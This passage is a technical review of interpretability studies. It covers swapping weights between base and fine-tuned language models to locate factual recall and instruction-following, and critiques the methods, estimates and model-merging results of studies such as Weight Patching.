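To separate them, Nief and colleagues used the reversal curse. As *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work, fine-tuning a model on "A is B" does not teach it "B is A". A model trained only on sentences that name Tom Cruise before Josh Hartnett can complete "Tom Cruise starred in a movie with" but not "Josh Hartnett starred in a movie with". Nief and colleagues trained a task model on one order only and a relation model on both. When tested on the order missing from the task model's training, both models can handle the form of the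 sentence, but only the relation model can supply the name.

They then moved parts of the relation model into the task model at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, moving just the attention output matrix and the MLPs worked nearly as well as moving all of attention and the MLPs. Most of the effect came from the last quarter of the network, which is four layers in Llama. The query, key and value matrices added little, presumably because both models had already learned which tokens to attend to in sentences of this form.

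The output matrix was more important than Nief and colleagues expected. Moving only the MLPs cut top-5 accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. They propose that fine-tuning changes the output matrix so that what it adds to the stream triggers the right response in the late MLPs. The swaps show that the output matrix and the MLPs work better together, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Nief and colleagues did not examine what the matrices compute.

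In earlier experiments, disabling attention harmed factual recall more than disabling the MLPs did. This is compatible with the swapping results, because disabling attention also removes the general ability to fetch the actor's name from earlier in the sentence. Swapping parts between the task and relation models keeps that ability and tests only what differs between the two.

A further experiment combined three checkpoints. Most of the hybrid came from the base model, which had seen none of the film data. At the first name, it used the task model's query, key and value matrices. At the last token, in the second half of the layers, it used the same task-model matrices, with the output matrix and MLPs from the relation model. One such hybrid recovered 63% of the fine-tuned performance, although nothing at the name came from the relation model. Based on the formula for mixed attention, the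 task model's matrices might help at the name because the last token's query also comes from the task model and should match keys from that model better than keys from the base.

Nief and colleagues conclude that recall requires task-specific attention at the name. "Requires" seems too strong for Gemma, which reached 53% in the position experiment when weights were swapped only at the last token, leaving base weights at the name.

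The design also has a weakness, because the task model has seen every pair of actors, only in the other order. The reversal curse prevents it from producing the answer, but its weights may still contain some information about the pair, and the "task" matrices could bring some of that into the hybrid. A task model trained on entirely different actors would rule this out.

### Real articles and larger models

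Template sentences differ greatly from the text that models usually learn from, so Nief and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, with five machine-written rephrasings of each. Swapping weights at the name and the last token again recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned accuracy, while swapping them at the remaining positions did no better than the base model. Each pathway alone was weaker than with the synthetic data, so they also reported top-50 accuracy. Twenty articles is a small sample, and Gemma's original training data might have mentioned some of the films, because news about a film often appears well before its release. The experiment supports the result for the two pathways together but adds little evidence for either one alone.

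Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, found the same two places in a larger model, OLMo-7B, by another method. They fine-tuned the model on invented facts and scored each attention head and MLP at each token position by the numerator of the recovery formula, where B can be the log-probability of the right answer. Computing this exactly would take a separate hybrid for every component and position, so they used a linear approximation. The approximation makes it practical to scan the whole network, but a linear estimate for one component at a time can miss interactions of the kind found in Gemma.

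Feng and colleagues tested conclusions that follow from a new fact rather than the fact itself. Their results suggest why it may matter where a model stores a fact. In one dataset, the model learned that "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and then had to say which language people speak in John Doe's city. The important weight changes were in early and middle MLPs at the person's name. In the other dataset, the model learned that "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" and then had to name the mayor of the city that contains Sensoji temple. The important changes were then in late MLPs at the last token.

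The order of the steps explains the difference. In the first case, the new fact must supply "Tokyo" early enough for later layers to look up the language. In the second, the model must first work out that the temple is in Tokyo, so a fact about Tokyo's mayor is useful only if stored in layers after that step. Training only the early layers let the model draw the first kind of conclusion but not the second, and training only the late layers did the reverse. The early and late copies of a fact may therefore look redundant when the model only has to repeat the fact, as in the film experiments, and still support different inferences. This is also a problem for editing methods that change a fact in one place.

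Models may also combine two routes to recall facts learned in pre-training. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied how four open models answer questions that depend on a date. One route ran through the subject's last token, where the date had already shaped the representation, and the other carried the date directly to the final position. The models used both routes for most questions, and the routes' contributions added together. The direct route differs from recall in the film experiments because it moves a date already in the prompt rather than producing a newly learned name from the weights.

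## Instruction following: how Weight Patching scores heads and neurons

A component can matter to a behaviour without storing any of it. For example, an attention head that fine-tuning left unchanged may only pass on a signal from a modified neuron in an earlier layer. Copying the head's output into the base model would make the head look important, for the same reason that activation patching has trouble separating enrichment from recall. Swapping the head's weights would have no effect, while swapping the neuron's weights would reproduce the signal there.

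Sun and colleagues designed Weight Patching (April 2026) to distinguish components that store a behaviour from those that only pass on a signal made earlier. They applied it to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B. Their six tasks come from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The tasks are to write everything in capitals, use no commas, add a title, divide the answer into sections, wrap it in quotation marks, and highlight a given number of passages.

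### Building the anchor

Sun and colleagues measure an internal state because the text itself is awkward to score. An answer can run to hundreds of tokens and has to follow the instruction throughout, so the probability of the next token is too limited a measure. Swapping a single neuron also rarely turns a failed answer into a correct one, so a pass-or-fail score would be zero for almost every component. They look for a direction in the residual stream that represents the instruction in the tuned model, and call it the anchor.

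They took the extraction procedure from Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), who introduced it in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*. It uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the instruction, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without a request for valid JSON. The tuned model reads both prompts, and the researcher subtracts one residual stream from the other at the last input token. Averaging over many pairs removes most of what is specific to each question:

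v_l = average over pairs of [z_l(with instruction) − z_l(without instruction)]

Here z_l is the stream after layer l. Sun and colleagues had between 406 and 483 examples per task. They used half of the data to extract the directions and the other half for analysis.

Each layer gives its own direction, and steering decides which one to use. Sun and colleagues added each direction to the base model's stream at the matching layer and measured how much of the accuracy gap to the tuned model closed. This is the recovery formula with steering in place of a swap. The strength of the push depends on the input:

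α(x) = μ − z(x) · v̂

where v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, z(x) is the base model's stream, and μ is the average value of z · v̂ in the tuned model when the prompt contains the instruction. If μ is 8 and the base model is at 3 on some prompt, steering adds 5 units.

Steering worked best in the middle-to-late layers. Sun and colleagues chose layer 17 of 28 in the 3B model, layer 20 of 32 in the 8B model and layer 27 of 40 in the 13B model. With the best layer for each task, steering brought the base models close to the tuned models' accuracy on all six tasks, and slightly above it in a few cases, such as adding a title. The steering directions came from the tuned models, and Stolfo and colleagues had already found that such directions transfer to base models. In Gemma 2 2B, the tuned model's directions even steered the base model better than the base model's own directions did.

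The score of a model M on a prompt x is then the similarity between its stream at the anchor layer and the anchor:

F(M, x) = sim(z(x | M), v)

The anchor gap is the difference between the two models on the same prompt:

G(x) = F(tuned, x) − F(base, x)

Computing F takes one pass over the prompt, and the model doesn't have to write anything.

### What a swap includes

For an MLP neuron, Weight Patching moves both sets of input weights, called gate and up, and the output weights, called down. In these models, the neuron adds

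g(x · gate) × (x · up) × down

to the stream. The gate and up weights are one column each of two input matrices, and the down weights are one row of the output matrix. In the 3B model this comes to 9,216 weights per neuron.

For an attention head, Weight Patching moves the head's part of the query matrix and its part of the output matrix. It leaves out the keys and values because of grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix to save memory. The 3B model has 24 query heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so three heads share each set. Swapping the keys for one head would also change the other two, so the score would no longer measure that head alone.

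This keeps each head's weights separate but leaves part of the weight difference untested. Key and value matrices make up a quarter of the attention weights in the 3B model and half in Llama-2-13B. Each head in Llama-2-13B has its own keys and values, so the argument about sharing does not apply there, but the general definition of a head's slice still omits them. If fine-tuning changed what a head carries over from earlier tokens by changing its value matrix, no head swap can show it. The swapped output matrix also acts on value vectors from the base model, which it may not fit. Neurons have neither problem, because all of a neuron's weights are swapped together. When Weight Patching gives heads lower scores than neurons, some of the difference may therefore come from the choice of slices.

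Embeddings and normalisation weights are not in any slice either.

### The exact score

The score of a component c is the share of the anchor gap that closes when the base model receives c's weights from the tuned model:

E_w(c) = average over x of [F(base with c swapped, x) − F(base, x)] / G(x)

This is recovery again, with similarity to the anchor as the measure of behaviour, but the formula divides by the gap on each prompt before averaging, so prompts with a tiny gap can dominate. Suppose the gap is 0.5 on one prompt and 0.01 on another, and a swap raises the similarity by 0.05 and 0.02 respectively. The two ratios are 10% and 200%, which average to 105%, but the swap closed 0.07 of a total gap of 0.51, or 14%. Dividing the average change by the average gap would avoid this.

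A high score is good evidence that a component's new weights can restore part of the internal state on their own. A low score is harder to interpret. If fine-tuning changed both the neuron that produces a signal and the head that reads it, the new head has no signal to read in the base model and scores near zero. But the base model's old head may read the new neuron's signal well enough to give that neuron a high score. Single swaps into a base model therefore give higher scores to components near the start of a chain, even when later ones also store part of the behaviour. Sun and colleagues word their claims fairly carefully, calling the high scorers "candidate source-side carriers" and saying that the label is relative to the pair of models and to the size of the units.

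Components after the anchor layer always score zero, because they cannot change an earlier point in the stream. In the 3B model, this affects the last 11 layers. For these layers, Sun and colleagues instead use the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. They compare the hybrid's next-token distribution with the tuned model's, and again divide the improvement by the full gap between the base and tuned models. Scores from before and after the anchor therefore measure different things and are not comparable.

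### Estimating all the scores at once

The exact score needs a separate hybrid for every component, and the 3B model has 672 heads and 229,376 neurons. Sun and colleagues avoid most of this work with a first-order estimate. It assumes that the anchor score changes in a straight line as the weights move from their base values to their tuned values:

estimate(c) = average over x of [Σₚ Δₚ · ∂F(base, x)/∂θₚ] / G(x)

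The sum runs over the weights in c's slice. Δₚ is the weight difference, and the derivative is the slope of the anchor score with respect to that weight in the base model. One backward pass gives the slopes for all weights, so computing the estimates for every head and neuron takes about as much computation as computing one. Panigrahi and colleagues used the same product of slope and change to guide their search for masks, and Feng and colleagues used a similar approximation for new facts.

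An example shows where the estimate goes wrong. Suppose a neuron's output is gate × up, and both factors rise from 1 in the base model to 3 in the tuned model. Suppose also that the anchor score rises by one for each unit of output, and that the anchor gap is 10.

- Exact score: the output rises from 1 × 1 = 1 to 3 × 3 = 9. The change is 8, and 8/10 = 0.8.
- Estimate: at the base values, the slope with respect to the gate is the value of up, which is 1, and the slope with respect to up is the value of the gate, also 1. Each rises by 2, so the estimated change is 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4, and 4/10 = 0.4.

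The missing 4 is the same interaction as in the toy model with two components in series. Here both factors belong to one neuron, so an exact swap includes the interaction, but the estimate leaves it out. A real neuron has a third factor, its down weights. If this factor also rises from 1 to 3, the exact change is 26 and the estimated change is 6.

The error can also go the other way. If the gate rises from 1 to 3 while up falls from 1 to 0, the output drops from 1 to 0, but the estimated change is 2 − 1 = +1, which has the wrong sign. If the gate is firmly closed in the base model, a small change does not open it, so the slopes are close to zero. The estimate is then also close to zero, however active the neuron becomes after fine-tuning. The estimate can therefore miss a neuron that fine-tuning has switched on, which is the kind of component the method is meant to find.

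Attribution patching makes the same approximation for activations and has these problems too. *AtP* (2024) identifies two cases where the method overlooks important components. In one, a head already gives nearly all of its attention to one position, so a small change to the query has almost no effect, while a large one could redirect the head completely. The same problem could affect query weights in Weight Patching. In the other, large positive and negative effects nearly cancel.

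Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that the leading error is the second-order term of the expansion:

error ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

where δ is the change and H is the matrix of second derivatives. In the example above, H has a 1 for the pair (gate, up) and zeros elsewhere, so the term is ½ × (2 × 2 + 2 × 2) = 4, exactly the missing amount. In real models, Zhang and Wang found that most of the error came from how the rest of the network responds to the change, and little of it from the nonlinearity at the component itself. The two kinds of curvature had almost no correlation. If the same is true of weights, one can't tell from a neuron's own formula whether its estimate is reliable.

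The tests covered only activations, and the errors varied a lot. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average error for the five most important components was 20% of the range of true effects on a task that involves choosing the name that completes a sentence, and 53% on a factual recall task. Adding the second-order term in five small steps reduced the error to 4% on the name task but only to 49% on the recall task.

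### Cost and fidelity

Sun and colleagues timed both methods on three RTX 4090 graphics cards. They also compared the top 20 heads and the top 1,000 neurons from the exact scores with those from the estimates, averaging the overlaps over the six tasks.

| Model | Components | Exact scores | Estimates | Overlap at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 heads | 385 s | 4 s | 66% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 229,376 neurons | 90,830 s | 6 s | 80% |
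| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 heads | 1,100 s | 5 s | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 458,752 neurons | 484,704 s | 5 s | 53% |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,600 heads | 3,097 s | 16 s | 66% |
| Llama-2-13B | 552,960 neurons | 1,766,161 s | 28 s | 49% |

Computing exact scores for neurons took about 25 hours on the 3B model and 20 days on the 13B model. Estimating them took under half a minute but used slightly more memory.

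An overlap of 49% is far better than chance, since two random lists of 1,000 neurons from the 13B model would share about two. But it also means that half of the neurons on the estimated list don't belong there. The fall from 80% to 49% may partly reflect the growing number of neurons, because the top 1,000 are a smaller share of a larger model. The overlap does not show how serious the mistakes are. A neuron that truly ranks 1,100th is a harmless inclusion, while one that ranks 100,000th is not. (The supplement describes the comparison as using the top ten MLP layers instead of the top 1,000 neurons, which is another reason not to lean heavily on these figures.)

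In the main text, Sun and colleagues present the estimate as a way to shortlist neurons, with exact swaps to confirm the top ones. In the supplement, however, they say that they used the estimates directly to locate components, and ran exact neuron swaps only on a limited set of cases for the timing comparison. Their neuron rankings are therefore mostly based on estimates. Later experiments actually swap or revert the selected neurons, but in groups, so they test the list as a whole rather than each neuron.

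Checking the shortlist with exact swaps would have been quick. At the speeds in the table, 1,000 neurons would take about 7 minutes on the 3B model (0.4 seconds per neuron) and 53 minutes on the 13B model (3.2 seconds per neuron). This would remove neurons that the estimate scores too high, but it would not find those scored too low to make the shortlist. A shortlist of 5,000 would include more of them and still take under five hours on the 13B model.

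### Tracing what supplies a head

A list of scores does not show how the components connect. To find out which neurons supply a given head, Sun and colleagues look at the head's input in three steps:

1. In the base model, compute the gradient of the anchor score with respect to the residual stream where the head reads it. They call this the need direction. It is the small change to the head's input that would raise the anchor score fastest.
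2. Define a new score, which is how far the head's input points along the need direction.
3. For each earlier neuron, multiply its weight difference by the slope of this new score, add up the products over the neuron's weights, and divide by the anchor gap.

The result is the link strength between the neuron and the head. Suppose moving the head's input one unit along the need direction raises the anchor score by 0.2, and the change in a neuron's weights would move the input by 3 units. If the anchor gap is 6, the link strength is 0.2 × 3 / 6 = 0.1.

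Sun and colleagues count a neuron as a source only if it has both a strong link and a high exact score E_w. The second requirement excludes neurons that only relay a signal from earlier in the model. They traced the 20 heads that ranked highest in activation patching and kept the 200 neurons with the largest absolute link strengths for each. Because they used absolute values, the lists can include neurons whose changes push the head's input in the wrong direction.

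The traced neurons overlap substantially with those that Weight Patching finds directly, and Sun and colleagues take this as support for their account. But some overlap is guaranteed by the arithmetic. Both methods multiply the same weight differences by slopes of the same anchor score, and if the need direction is held fixed, the chain rule makes the link strength the part of a neuron's first-order estimate that passes through the head's input. Comparing the traced neurons with a ranking by exact scores, or with neurons traced from randomly chosen heads, would be a stronger test.

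### How far to trust the anchor

The scores for heads and neurons before the anchor layer depend on the anchor being a good stand-in for following the instruction. The success of steering is some evidence that it is. Sun and colleagues also repeated the analysis on the 8B model for the capital letters task, using the KL divergence instead of similarity to the anchor, and found largely the same top 20 heads and top 200 neurons. The pattern also barely changed when they used the same examples for extraction and analysis, or when they used only about 50 examples. The result is therefore stable, but they compared the anchor with KL on only one task in one model.

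Steering success is weaker evidence than it looks, because many directions can steer equally well. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) extracted directions for traits such as formality and politeness, using either the difference in means or the main axis of variation in the activations. The two directions were often far apart, with cosine similarities from −0.54 to 0.32, yet steering with either gave similar scores. This comparison doesn't include an unsteered model, so some of the similarity could mean that neither direction had much effect. Regardless of this experiment, different vectors can steer identically, because adding a direction that has no effect on later layers doesn't change the output.

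That matters more for Weight Patching than for steering, because Weight Patching uses the direction to measure other components. Suppose a stream has two coordinates, only the first affects the output, and the anchor is (1, 1). Steering along (1, 1) works. A component that adds (2, 0) to the stream changes the behaviour and one that adds (0, 2) doesn't, but if similarity is the dot product, Weight Patching would give both the same score because they move the stream equally far towards the anchor.

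Steering may also work through a mechanism the model does not normally use. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) cites earlier work in which patching a direction flipped a model's behaviour even though the unmodified model did not use that direction. The usual tests of sufficiency and necessity did not detect this. Such an anchor would pass the steering test and still lead to the wrong components.

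The anchor also determined the choice of tasks. IFEval has 25 types of instruction, and Sun and colleagues kept the six whose directions were strong enough to use. Weak directions are common. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared 36 datasets and found that steering works better where activations with and without the behaviour form clearly separate groups along the line between their means. Some instructions are also poorly suited to averaging. Stolfo and colleagues had little success with instructions to end on a particular sentence, probably because the sentence differs from prompt to prompt and averaging removes it. The six tasks are therefore the ones that a single fixed direction represents well, and the tuned models may store the other instructions differently.

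Even with a good anchor, a swap that scores 0.3 has closed 30% of the gap in similarity, but not necessarily 30% of the gap in instructions followed. The text may not change at all until the similarity passes some threshold. Measuring how much of the behaviour has moved requires building the hybrid, generating text with it, and checking the answers.

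## Instruction following: what Weight Patching found

Sun and colleagues propose that instruction tuning divides the work of following an instruction into three stages. Neurons in the early layers produce an internal signal for the instruction, attention heads in the middle layers gather it and pass it on, and neurons in the late layers turn it into text. Their experiments give good evidence that the new weights of some early neurons can restore part of the behaviour on their own, but weaker evidence that the heads merely pass on a signal and that the three stages form a chain.

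Most of the detailed results come from Llama-3.2-3B on one task, writing everything in capitals. Sun and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis on the other five tasks and on the two larger Llama pairs. They kept only tasks with a usable anchor, and all six concern the form of an answer, such as its punctuation, layout or capitalisation, so the results may not carry over to instructions about length or particular words. This is a large gap, since the test examples that Stolfo and colleagues drew from IFEval include 203 about including or avoiding certain words, compared with 163 about format.

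### Two rankings of the same components

Sun and colleagues compared Weight Patching with activation patching between the two models. In the activation patching, both models read the same prompt, and one component's output in the tuned model replaces the same component's output in the base model. The score is again the share of the anchor gap that closes.

On the capitals task, activation patching gave the highest scores to heads in the middle layers and neurons near them, while Weight Patching gave the highest scores to neurons in the early layers. Few components ranked near the top under both methods, and the pattern was the same in the 8B and 13B models.

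Sun and colleagues infer that the middle heads matter mainly because of the signal they receive. Copying a head's output carries that signal over, but swapping its weights does not.

But single swaps into a base model favour early components, and the head swaps leave out the key and value matrices. Activation patching favours later components, because outputs closer to the anchor layer have accumulated more changes. The two rankings would probably differ in this way even if fine-tuning had stored the behaviour evenly across the layers.

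Sun and colleagues also ranked the neurons using only part of each neuron's weights. The gate weights or the up weights alone reproduced much of the full ranking, while the down weights alone did much worse. Restoring the neurons chosen by the gate and up weights together worked best on average across the six tasks. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly changed when these neurons respond, rather than what they add to the residual stream. But the linear estimate may understate the role of the down weights, because their contribution to the estimate is close to zero for any neuron that is inactive in the base model.

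In all three models, the weights changed more in the MLPs than in attention, especially in the gate matrices. This fits the account but adds little support for it, because the size of a change poorly predicts its effect.

### Removing and restoring groups of components

To test what the top-ranked components do, Sun and colleagues removed them from the tuned model and, separately, restored them in the base model. They restored between 1% and 5% of the heads or neurons at a time. The table summarises the pattern in their graphs for the capitals task.

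| Group | Removed from the tuned model | Restored in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Heads before the anchor layer, ranked by activation patching | sharp drop | little recovery |
| Neurons before the anchor layer, ranked by Weight Patching | sharp drop | much stronger recovery |
| Heads after the anchor layer | some of them matter | little recovery |
| Neurons after the anchor layer | rapid drop | large recovery |

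Sample answers show the same contrast. With the early neurons restored, the base model wrote in capitals on one task and, on another, put its title in double angle brackets as instructed. It did neither when the components from activation patching were restored instead.

The account is best supported for the early neurons. Sun and colleagues moved the actual weights and scored the model's answers, so the result doesn't depend on the anchor being a perfect measure or on each neuron's estimated score being accurate.

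The result for the middle heads has two possible explanations. The heads may have learned nothing and only pass on a signal, as Sun and colleagues suggest. Or they may have learned something that is useful only when the early neurons have changed as well, as in the toy model with two components in series. Either would produce a large drop when the heads are missing and little recovery when they are restored alone.

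Setting the heads back to their base weights in the tuned model would help to show whether they learned something in fine-tuning or only pass on a signal. Heads that only pass on a signal should work just as well with their old weights. Sun and colleagues use the term "ablation", which normally means switching a component off. That also removes whatever the head could do before fine-tuning, so a drop in performance shows that the tuned model uses the head, but not that training changed it.

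Restoring the late neurons alone recovered much of the behaviour. If they only acted on a signal from the early neurons, as the idea of a chain implies, this should have achieved little, because the base model would not supply the signal. Perhaps the base model already produces a weak version of the signal, and the new late neurons respond to it more strongly. Or they may push the model towards capital letters regardless of the prompt.

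The same doubt applies to the early neurons. All of the scores come from prompts that contain the instruction, so a swap that made the base model always write in capitals would score as well as one that made it follow the instruction. Running the hybrid on the same questions without the instruction would distinguish these cases. Even if the hybrid used capitals only when instructed, the swapped neurons might be amplifying an ability the base model already had, which is not quite what "storing" the behaviour suggests.

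Sun and colleagues also found that removing a fairly small set of early neurons could make performance collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. Removing late neurons had a more gradual, additive effect, and their output weights often promoted recognisable tokens, such as ones related to capitalisation. Neither finding is very strong, because removing the late neurons also caused an abrupt collapse on the title task, and the late neurons were chosen by their effect on the next token, so a link to relevant tokens is to be expected.

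### How much the late layers depend on the early ones

A separate experiment measures how well the late changes work without the early ones. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) used five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. For each prompt, Zhou found the first point where the two models chose different tokens, then measured how much higher the tuned model's token scored than the base model's.

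Zhou ran all four combinations of early and late layers from the base and tuned models. The late layers began about 60% of the way through the network, which for Llama-3.1-8B is almost exactly where Sun and colleagues placed their anchor. Feeding the base model's internal state into the tuned late layers is equivalent to swapping those layers' weights into the base model, so the results can be expressed as recovery and reversion loss.

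On average, the tuned late layers added 0.76 logits (the raw scores a model gives to tokens) to the margin when they followed the base model's early layers, and 2.44 when they followed the tuned ones. Recovery and reversion loss are both divided by the same gap, so the late layers' reversion loss is about 3.2 times their recovery. The late changes do something useful on their own, but most of their effect depends on what the early layers have learned. Adding the tuned late layers moved the tuned model's token into first place in 22% of cases after the base model's early layers, and in 51% after the tuned early layers.

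Zhou's experiment supports a division of labour between early and late layers. It also suggests that a strong result from restoring late neurons doesn't show that the last stage is independent. Zhou moved whole layers, so it doesn't test the roles of heads and neurons.

How much the late layers depend on changes in the early layers also varies with the training. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, the late layers added 3.43 on maths prompts when they followed the base model's early layers and 3.28 when they followed OpenMath2's own, so they depended little on the earlier changes.

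To find out what creates the dependence, Zhou trained pairs of adapters to give the same answers in the same four formats (plain text, JSON, XML or reversed). One adapter received ordinary requests for a format, while the other received made-up codes that it had to learn. The codes increased the late layers' dependence on the early ones by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the increase appeared in all six pairs of training runs. One interpretation is that a model has to learn to read a new code in its early layers, but can already read a request in plain English. If so, early neurons may be less important for following familiar instructions than for learning new ones. But the size of the effect varied a lot between runs, and in two of the three Llama models trained on codes, the late layers still worked better after the base model's early layers than after their own.

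Other swaps between base and instruction-tuned models point to late MLPs instead. *The Convergence Gap* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models settle on their next token later in the network than base models do. Among the parts it tested, swapping the late MLPs changed this delay the most, in both directions, and random changes of matching size did not reproduce the effect. This finding is compatible with early neurons being important, because the delay and the anchor are different measures. A claim about where instruction tuning is located therefore needs to specify which behaviour the swaps measured.

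### Whether the early neurons supply the heads

If the early neurons produce the signal that the middle heads pass on, tracing back from the heads should lead to the same neurons that Weight Patching finds directly. Sun and colleagues traced back from 20 heads for each task and measured how much the two lists of neurons overlapped.

Averaged over the six tasks, the overlap in the 3B model was 0.54 for the best-matching head and 0.35 over all twenty heads. The figures were almost the same in the 8B model (0.57 and 0.34) and the 13B model (0.54 and 0.37). With lists of 5,000 neurons, the 3B figures were 0.53 and 0.35. Two random lists of that length would share 2% to 4% of their neurons.

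The overlap is far above chance, but some of it is guaranteed because the two calculations share weight differences and gradients. It also varies by task. In the 3B model, the best head reached 0.78 on the capitals task but only 0.41 on dividing an answer into sections. The capitals task, which is the example Sun and colleagues rely on most, had the highest overlap in all three models and so fits their account best.

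They also looked at where the important heads attend. In the tuned models, these heads gave much more attention to each token of the instruction than to other tokens. The difference was much smaller for the same heads in the base model and for random heads in the tuned model. Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads read and route the instruction rather than store the behaviour.

The heads do seem to read the instruction, but they may also store part of the behaviour. According to the supplement, Sun and colleagues selected these heads with Weight Patching, so the heads' own new weights help to restore the signal. That makes them candidates for storage by the standard the study applies to neurons. The heads may attend to the instruction because of their new query weights, or because changes in earlier layers altered their input. Measuring the attention again after swapping only the query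 weights would show how much each contributes.

### Other tasks and other models

The contrast between heads and neurons appeared on all six tasks, but in each of the three Llama models, few of the top heads or neurons for one task were also near the top for another. Some of this difference was inevitable, since each task has its own anchor and therefore its own scores.

Sun and colleagues took the top 2,000 early neurons for one task in the 3B model, restored them in the base model, and tested the result on all six tasks. Recovery was usually highest on the task for which the neurons had been selected. This pattern was clearer for neurons found by Weight Patching than for those traced from the activation-patched heads. Other tasks also showed some recovery. The tuned model therefore seems to have partly separate neurons for different instructions, rather than one general mechanism for following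 instructions.

Sun and colleagues also tested three models outside the Llama family, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 3B, on the capitals task and found the same contrast between heads and neurons. But they pooled all the layers in these tests, so the results can't show whether the important neurons come before or after the heads. The evidence for the order of the three stages therefore comes only from the Llama models.

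### Restoring the top 5%

In another test, Sun and colleagues gave the base model the tuned weights of the top 5% of heads and neurons together. This recovered a substantial part of the instruction-following accuracy at all three model sizes. Components identified by Weight Patching consistently did better than those identified by activation patching.

In the 3B model, 5% comes to about 34 heads and 11,500 neurons, or roughly 130 million weights, about 4% of the model. Panigrahi and colleagues needed only 0.01% for classification, but the comparison is rough because their masks could select individual weights, while Weight Patching swaps all of a selected neuron's weights together.

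Weight Patching had an advantage over activation patching because the test swaps components' weights, and only Weight Patching ranks components by the estimated effect of that swap. A harder comparison would be with the 5% of components whose weights changed most.

Accuracy on IFEval can also overstate how well a hybrid works, because a program checks only the format. A model that writes nonsense without commas passes the no-comma test. Sensible answers can also pass by luck. Stolfo and colleagues found that models met about 10% of the format instructions even when the prompt didn't include them. They therefore had GPT-4o answer five yes-or-no questions about how well each response dealt with the request itself. The same check on the hybrids would show whether they follow the instruction while still answering the question.

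### Merging expert models by component score

Sun and colleagues also used the scores to combine several fine-tuned models into one. They took three versions of Llama-2-13B, each an expert in instructions, mathematics or code. For every head and neuron c, they set negative scores to zero and gave each expert k a share in proportion to its score:

αₖ(c) = sₖ(c) / Σₘ sₘ(c)

θ_c(merged) = θ_c(base) + Σₖ αₖ(c) · Δₖ,c

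If two experts score 0.03 and 0.01 on a neuron, the merged neuron takes 75% of the first expert's weight difference and 25% of the second's. If only one expert has a positive score, the neuron takes all of that expert's weight difference, as in an ordinary weight swap. If no expert has a positive score, all experts get equal shares, as they do for the embeddings and normalisation weights. Plain averaging uses equal shares for every weight.

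The table gives average scores over six benchmarks: two for code, two for mathematics, one for general knowledge, and IFEval. The earlier methods include task arithmetic, which adds up the weight differences, and others that trim or reweight the differences first. The last two columns average the five benchmarks other than IFEval.

| Experts merged | Plain averaging | Best earlier method | Component scores | Best earlier method, no IFEval | Component scores, no IFEval |
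|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code + instruction | 34.05 | 34.53 (DARE TIES) | 37.75 | 34.78 (DARE TIES) | 34.51 |
| Code + maths | 29.79 | 33.74 (WIDEN) | 33.16 | 35.74 (task arithmetic) | 34.92 |
| Instruction + maths | 34.61 | 36.74 (WIDEN) | 37.65 | 37.92 (WIDEN) | 37.61 |
| All three | 33.41 | 36.99 (WIDEN) | 37.79 | 38.10 (WIDEN) | 36.91 |

Merging by component score beat plain averaging every time and had the best overall average in three of the four combinations. In the fourth, code plus maths, WIDEN and task arithmetic both did better. Sun and colleagues suggest that these two experts have more in common, so there is less to gain from choosing between them component by component.

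The whole advantage over earlier methods comes from IFEval. Without that benchmark, an earlier method is ahead in all four combinations. This is some evidence that the scores identify components that matter for following instructions, but not that they are a better guide to merging in general.

The margins over WIDEN are also less reliable than they look, because Sun and colleagues seem to have taken the earlier methods' scores from *Activation-Informed Merging of Large Language Models* (Nobari, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues, 2025) and measured the rest themselves. The scores for all the earlier methods are identical in the two papers, but those for the single experts differ, by as much as four points on one benchmark. Sun and colleagues' scores for the single experts are slightly lower on average, so the mismatch doesn't obviously favour their method.

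The comparison also leaves out the improvement that Nobari and colleagues proposed, which keeps a merged model closer to the base in weights that receive large activations. With this added, WIDEN averages 37.50 for instruction plus maths and 37.64 for all three experts. This reduces the lead of merging by component score to 0.15 points in both cases.

The largest gain is hard to explain as preserving what the instruction expert had learned. The base model scores 23.59 on IFEval and the instruction expert scores 35.51, but merging the instruction and code experts gives 53.97, a recovery of about 255% of the instruction expert's gain over the base model. Even plain averaging reaches 40.30. Something about combining the two experts improves instruction following beyond either one, and the account of source neurons doesn't predict this.

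Even a reliable gain from merging would be only indirect evidence about where a behaviour is stored. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) searched for the edit to each of 24 randomly chosen attention heads that would make a model most truthful. Editing any one of five of these heads worked about as well as a successful edit to a larger set, so success at one head could not show that truthfulness was located there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that causal tracing, a form of activation patching, did not indicate which layer was best to edit, and concluded that finding a mechanism and changing a behaviour may be different problems.

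Shuffling the scores among the neurons in each layer before merging would be a more direct test. Each expert would keep its overall share of the layer, but the scores would no longer match the neurons that Weight Patching picked out. If the merged model did just as well on IFEval, the gain would come from the balance between the experts rather than from locating the right neurons.

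## Refusal: moving weights from a safety-trained model into its base

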